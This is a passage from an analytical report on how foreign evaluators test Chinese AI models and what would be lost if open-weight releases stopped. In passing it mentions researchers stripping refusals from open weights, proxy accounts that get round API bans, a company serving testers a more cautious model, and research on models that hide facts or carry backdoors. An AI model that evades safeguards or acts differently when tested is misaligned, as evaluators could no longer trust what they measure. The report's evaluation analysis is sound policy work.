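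### Why closed American models are easier to test

The leading American models are also closed, but CAISI tests them in more depth than an ordinary customer could. For the K3 comparison, the American developers let the institutes use versions without system-level safeguards. A closed model therefore need not be poorly understood if its developer cooperates.

Cooperation solves only some of the problems. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to provide the right model, and the private questions still leave the evaluator's machines. CAISI accepts that risk with American companies, which are subject to American law and have reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

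Alibaba or ByteDance could in principle offer CAISI the same kind of access, but both sides would have reasons to hesitate. The company would be helping a rival government study its best model, possibly against Beijing's wishes, and CAISI would be sending its private tests to a Chinese company. Chinese organisations such as Concordia AI may find it easier to arrange access. Their results would be useful abroad, but Western governments couldn't repeat tests that depended on special access.

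### Beijing's position on foreign access

The claim that Beijing might limit foreign access comes from the same July 2026 Reuters report. Three people familiar with the discussions said officials had met leading technology companies over the previous month to talk about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models.

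According to the report, the officials had not settled the scope of any restrictions, which might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. Neither the ministry nor the companies responded to Reuters. The report also describes a May discussion among Chinese legal experts that hints at what the rules might look like. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. The most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

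Soon afterwards, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster warns against treating this as a final decision, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and in Webster's view Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. He thinks fear of political dissent is unlikely to cause a clampdown, since the state already monitors the domestic internet closely. He finds a hacking threat to China a more plausible cause, and cites the K3 assessment in discussing why this threat had not yet changed Beijing's position.

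The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party see stronger official support. They describe open-weight releases as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. If they are right, Beijing has a reason to let the releases continue. But the committees also say that the companies have begun to earn revenue from the wide use of their models, and a company with enough loyal customers may gain less from giving away its next model.

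Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that a draft the government released on 16 October would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. The Ministry of Commerce described the draft as routine and not aimed at any country. It covers 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the controls could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

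Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said on 22 October that the controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, but not to foreign use of Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps. A foreign customer could keep using a restricted model, but a laboratory that wanted to download and evaluate it would need the developer to get permission.

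According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. By this account, then, the state would supervise open release, not forbid it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

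## What would be lost if the releases stopped

What evaluators would lose depends on how Chinese developers restricted access to their models. A two-week delay would do them little harm. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and closed their APIs to foreigners, nearly all foreign testing of new Chinese models would end.

### Four kinds of closure

The mildest restriction is a delay, as with GLM-5.3, which customers could use for some weeks before anyone could download it. A company can also withhold its flagship's weights and keep publishing smaller models, as Alibaba plans to do with Qwen4. In a third case, Chinese developers publish no new weights but still sell API access abroad. In a fourth, foreigners can't use the APIs either.

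| Measurement | Weights delayed by weeks | Only the flagship closed | No new weights, APIs open | No new weights, APIs closed to foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Survives, though private tests wait | Survives on public tests, weakens on private ones | As for a closed flagship, but for every new model | Ends, apart from Chinese results |
| Cyber capability | Weakens until the weights arrive | Weakens for the flagship | Weakens for every new model, since filters can lower scores | Ends |
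| Safeguards | Tests of the service survive, tests of the weights wait | Only the flagship's service remains testable | Only services remain testable | Ends |
| Censorship | Survives, but its source is unclear for some weeks | Survives for answers, ends for their source in the flagship | Survives for answers, ends for their source | Mostly ends |
| Architecture and internals | Waits | Ends for the flagship | Ends for new models | Ends for new models |

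If only the flagship is closed, smaller open models from the same family can still provide evidence about it. An evaluator could run a small open Qwen4 model on private tests using its own hardware, then run both models on public tests, using Alibaba's API for the flagship. If the small model did much worse on the private tests than its public scores suggested, the flagship's public scores would be suspect too, because Alibaba probably trained both on much of the same data. The small model might also show how the family handles political subjects. It would be a poor guide to whether the flagship can break into a company's network, because the small model may lack that skill even if the flagship has it.

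Foreign researchers might get around a ban on using the Chinese APIs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep Chinese developers off their services, but the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that major Chinese developers reached American models this way. However, a government institute could hardly publish results from such access, and the company could close the account halfway through a test.

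*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) argues that Beijing is moving towards allowing basic models to be released freely, requiring security reviews for frontier models and restricting the most sensitive models to domestic use. If officials held back the models with the most dangerous capabilities, the remaining open models would make Chinese AI look weaker and safer than it is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, warns that officials may misclassify some models because nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities.

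Official support for open source would not prevent this. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that a promise to give the world open models need not cover the best ones. Companies can also move from closed to open. Baidu used to keep its models closed but began publishing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

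### How a new release policy could look like a slowdown

A capability lag measured only on open models is the best Chinese model's lag behind the best American model plus the newest open Chinese model's lag behind the best Chinese one. To use invented numbers, suppose the best Chinese model has stayed eight months behind the best American one, and the newest open model performs like the best Chinese model of six months ago. The open model then matches an American model from 14 months ago, so anyone who tests only open weights will report a 14-month lag.

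Suppose Chinese companies used to publish their best models immediately but now hold each one back for six months, while their research continues at the same speed.

| Months since the change | Lag of the best Chinese model | Lag of the newest open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 |

For the first six months no new open model appears, and the measured lag grows by a month every month, just as it would if Chinese research had stopped. The lag then levels off. Over the whole year, the open models gain only six months' worth of progress, so an analyst who compared the first and last of them would conclude that Chinese progress had halved, and might attribute the slowdown to export controls.

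Time would show which explanation is right, because a laboratory that has really slowed keeps falling further behind, while one that publishes after a fixed delay does not. API scores would show this sooner, as long as foreigners could still get them. Without an API, outsiders could also make the opposite mistake, because a company that was short of chips and had nothing new to publish could let them believe it was keeping a strong model secret.

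Six months would be a large error compared with the lag of Chinese systems, which *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report on Chinese AI and American national security, puts at roughly three to 12 months over the past two years. So far the bias is probably small. By Alibaba's own figures, the closed Qwen4-Max lost to the open Kimi K3.1 by a wide margin on one of its two main coding tests. But the wording of headlines already matters. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag for open-weight models. If a reader drops "open-weight", it becomes a claim about China as a whole, which holds only while the best Chinese models are open.

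### The case that the loss would be large

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published *Openness Made All of This Possible* in response to reports from July 2026 that Washington might restrict Chinese open models. It argues that anyone, including American government evaluators, can now examine and test these models, and that a ban would make them opaque to Americans while everyone else kept access. British or Japanese institutes could still test new Chinese models and publish the results under an American ban, but nobody abroad could if Beijing stopped the releases.

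Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter making the related argument that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. The number of outside teams that tested GLM-5.2 supports this. Microsoft has a commercial reason to want more open models, because it rents out servers on which customers run them.

Others worry about being surprised by Chinese progress. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says much of the American debate is about what Chinese models might do later, more than what they can do now. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says DeepSeek's release wiped billions off American technology stocks because it revealed that China was closer than people had thought. It mainly argues that governments should care less about who leads and more about what models can do. On that view, the ability to evaluate the models is what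 is worth protecting.

The DeepSeek episode is weaker evidence for the value of open weights than it appears. DeepSeek had been publishing weights for more than a year before R1, and R1 still came as a shock. Anyone could have tested the earlier models, but few people outside the field paid attention to the results. Weights also show only what a company has finished building, so tests of GLM-5.2 gave no warning of GLM-5.3.

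Evaluators, too, have not made full use of the open weights. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of part of Remler's report, notes that the most rigorous research on whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon has excluded Chinese systems. One study in February 2026 tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet DeepSeek R1, which anyone could download, had scored 38.6% on the text-only questions of a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6%. If releases stopped, researchers could still run that study on R1 but not on its successors.

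### The case that it would be small

If the releases stopped, outsiders could still measure ordinary skills through APIs, at least while the APIs stay open to foreigners and have room for them. Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end web coding within a day of its launch, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Nobody could download K3 until ten days later. But Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. APIs are much less useful for measuring hacking ability, because the host's filters can lower the score, and for any test whose questions have to stay private.

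Another objection is that open models never showed what Chinese companies keep for internal use or what the military has. That makes the evidence incomplete, but it still has value. The Huxiu translation says public information can't fully reveal how mature China's military AI is. But it also cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that China increasingly uses Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models for tasks such as intelligence analysis. If Chinese analysts work with those models, a test of the published weights shows the minimum they can do with them.

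Another argument is that benchmark scores are the wrong thing to watch, because they don't measure how many factories use a model. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told the House Select Committee that China is working on everything from chips to applications, and that its policymakers want useful AI more than artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress.

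Scores are also a poor guide to computing power. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, explains that most of the computing behind a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final training run, the only part outsiders can estimate from the model's size. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders put China roughly two years behind the United States because it is short of computing power. In 2026 tests, however, Chinese models were about three to eight months behind.

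All of this is true, and it is a good reason not to treat a capability lag as a measure of national power. But it doesn't make the loss smaller, because analysts could never answer those questions from the weights. To learn how widely Chinese industry uses AI, they already need other records, such as the announcements by more than 20 large state-owned industrial companies that began adopting R1 within weeks of its release.

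The sceptics' better argument is that ending the releases would reduce the need for some measurements as well as the ability to make them. Much of the testing exists because the weights are public. UK AISI measures the hacking skill of open models to find out what any attacker could soon download, and researchers remove refusals to see what a criminal could do with the result. If Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3's successor private, ordinary criminals could not retrain the model, and defenders could learn most of what they needed to know about that group from the refusal rate of Z.ai's service.

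Withholding the weights doesn't help against an attacker who has them anyway, such as a Chinese state agency or a thief. A closed model could be more dangerous to people defending against these attackers than an open one, and they would know less about it. The loss would therefore be greatest for people who study state hacking or the inner workings of models, and smallest for a business choosing a coding assistant.

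### Substitutes for the weights

API tests have produced the most results, including the early scores for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, most of the studies of political refusals, and the publicly checkable scores for Qwen4-Max. But they have the limits already described for K3 and Qwen4-Max, and they can't replace white-box analysis at all.

Developers' papers have been valuable mainly in combination with the weights. DeepSeek's report on V3 supplied the token count that outsiders needed to estimate its training compute, and the files confirmed the model's size. With a paper alone, readers would have to trust both numbers. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays Moonshot's statement that better design raised K3's computing efficiency by 250%. It gives no method for the figure, so nobody can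 verify it from the article. Papers might also become less informative if developers stopped releasing weights, because a company that closes a model to protect its methods has the same reason to leave them out of its paper. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute.

Chinese evaluators could keep testing models that foreigners can't reach. Concordia AI has already published findings on loss of control that are unflattering to the companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of leading models, which found that none had crossed its "red lines" (thresholds for intolerable risk). Ma and colleagues, most of them also in Shanghai, have tested a closed Doubao model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a growing number of Chinese organisations that run safety evaluations, but adds that the science of measuring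 AI is immature worldwide.

These results are useful, and foreign researchers can check the methods behind them on older open models. But they will find it harder to know which results are missing. A Chinese organisation might find that a closed model is excellent at attacking foreign networks and decide, or be ordered, not to publish. Quartz (2026) reports that officials have discussed treating the unauthorised disclosure of proprietary AI as a national security violation. Such a rule could make evaluators cautious even about findings they were free to share.

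Users notice things that formal tests miss. They were the first to see DeepSeek V3 call itself ChatGPT. Usage records also show which models they choose. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites OpenRouter as evidence that businesses were moving to cheaper Chinese models even before K3. Popularity depends on price as well as quality, so it is weak evidence of ability. If the releases stopped, new Chinese models would also be missing from download counts, a common measure. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models account for 41% of a year's downloads.

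Intelligence agencies can look for information that released files don't contain, such as details of unreleased models, chip purchases and military contracts. The public has seen little of what they have found. The House committees drew on classified material and a September 2026 advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. Because people outside government can't test the claims in a secret briefing, such reporting could replace some of what officials know but almost none of the evidence that independent researchers can check.

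Ordinary contact between researchers is a source of information somewhere between user reports and intelligence. In AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, Lambert describes a tour of leading Chinese laboratories that taught him about their research culture and shortage of computing power. Such visits depend on goodwill, and travel in the other direction has become harder. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad.

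Negotiated access would be the closest replacement. A developer could let an evaluator use a model without filters, as American companies do for CAISI, or even run it on a sealed machine. No Chinese company appears to have made a public agreement of this kind with CAISI or UK AISI. The nearest precedent is the early access to GLM-5.3 that Z.ai gave selected security partners. The AI safety institute that Chinese experts built (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) could one day act as a go-between, testing closed models in China with methods agreed abroad.

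### A deadline that assumes quick access

Remler's main recommendation shows how much American planning relies on open releases. Remler proposes that the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, publish a national security risk assessment of each major Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The deadline would apply to new model families and to upgrades on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-0528. At a minimum, the department would cover seven named developers and repeat CAISI's 2025 tests of hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Officials and perhaps allies would get any classified part within 96 hours. Remler asks Congress for at least $10–20 million a year to pay for the work.

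Remler argues that CAISI could work this fast if its leaders told it to, but doesn't explain how it would obtain the models. The report's opening summary describes Chinese systems as available for anyone to download, and its introduction says that every system in a wave of releases around the Lunar New Year had open weights. But that wave included ByteDance's Doubao 2.0, and ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. The summary also lists Baidu among the seven developers, while the Huxiu translation of a later passage instead lists ByteDance, whose flagship CAISI could not download.

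Kimi K3 would have exposed the gap a month after Remler's report came out. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, so an assessment would have been due on 19 July, eight days before it released the weights. CAISI could have run the three required tests through an API, but that would have tested Moonshot's service rather than the model people later downloaded. The classified part would have been harder still. Remler separately recommends keeping secret tests off commercial clouds because the companies that run them could log sensitive questions, and that objection applies more strongly to a Chinese developer's own servers.

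Remler also wants the department to announce in advance which systems it will test. This does no harm with open weights, because everyone downloads the same files. But a company that serves its model only through an API would know roughly when to expect the testers and could give them a more cautious version.

Even with the weights, CAISI has not yet worked this fast in public. It published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro after seven days and those for GLM-5.2 after 31. Remler complains that the department's first three assessments came out weeks or months late, but this is unfair in the case of V4 Pro. Remler may have written the complaint before that report came out, since it refers to three assessments and then calls "both" of them delayed.

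### What the old weights would still be good for

If a company stopped releasing weights, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says existing products "will not break. They will fall behind." The weights would also become outdated as evidence. GLM-5.3 would remain proof that a Chinese company could build a model that good by August 2026, but each month it would be a poorer guide to what Chinese companies can currently build.

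CAISI's scale allows a rough estimate of how quickly the last open model would fall behind. A 400-point lead on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, American models gained about 58 points a month. The table assumes that Chinese models improve at the same speed and that the last open one was the best in China when it came out. It compares that model with the best closed Chinese model some months later, on a task that the open model solves half the time. The last column assumes half the speed, because American progress was unusually fast in that period.

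| Months since the last open release | Advantage in odds of the newest model | Its chance of solving the task | Its chance at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 times | 73% | 62% |
| 6 | 7 times | 88% | 73% |
| 12 | 53 times | 98% | 88% |

The advantage doubles about every two months at the full speed and about every four at half that speed. After half a year, the old weights would be a poor guide to the best Chinese model, and after a year they would mostly be of historical interest. This fits the release pattern described in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), where a new open model draws attention every four to six months by coming close to the best closed ones.

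Findings about hacking ability can go out of date faster. Remler warned in June 2026 that a system too weak for autonomous attacks early in the year could be capable of them by the end of it. GLM-5.3 was building complete browser attacks by September. Results on safeguards don't stay current much longer. CAISI's results for R1-0528 were very poor, and its results for GLM-5.2, less than ten months later, were much better.

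Research on how models work would stay useful longest. Casademunt and colleagues used R1-0528 in 2026 to study how a model hides facts, and the model's age did not weaken their findings about it. Researchers can use old Chinese models to develop methods for finding backdoors or hidden knowledge, then apply those methods to any new weights that appear. They can also run a new benchmark on several years of old models, which would give them a baseline for judging an API's scores.

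Old weights would lose their value as evidence faster than they became less dangerous. Other people can train GLM-5.3 further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2's base model, so attackers may eventually have a more capable version than the one available in August 2026.
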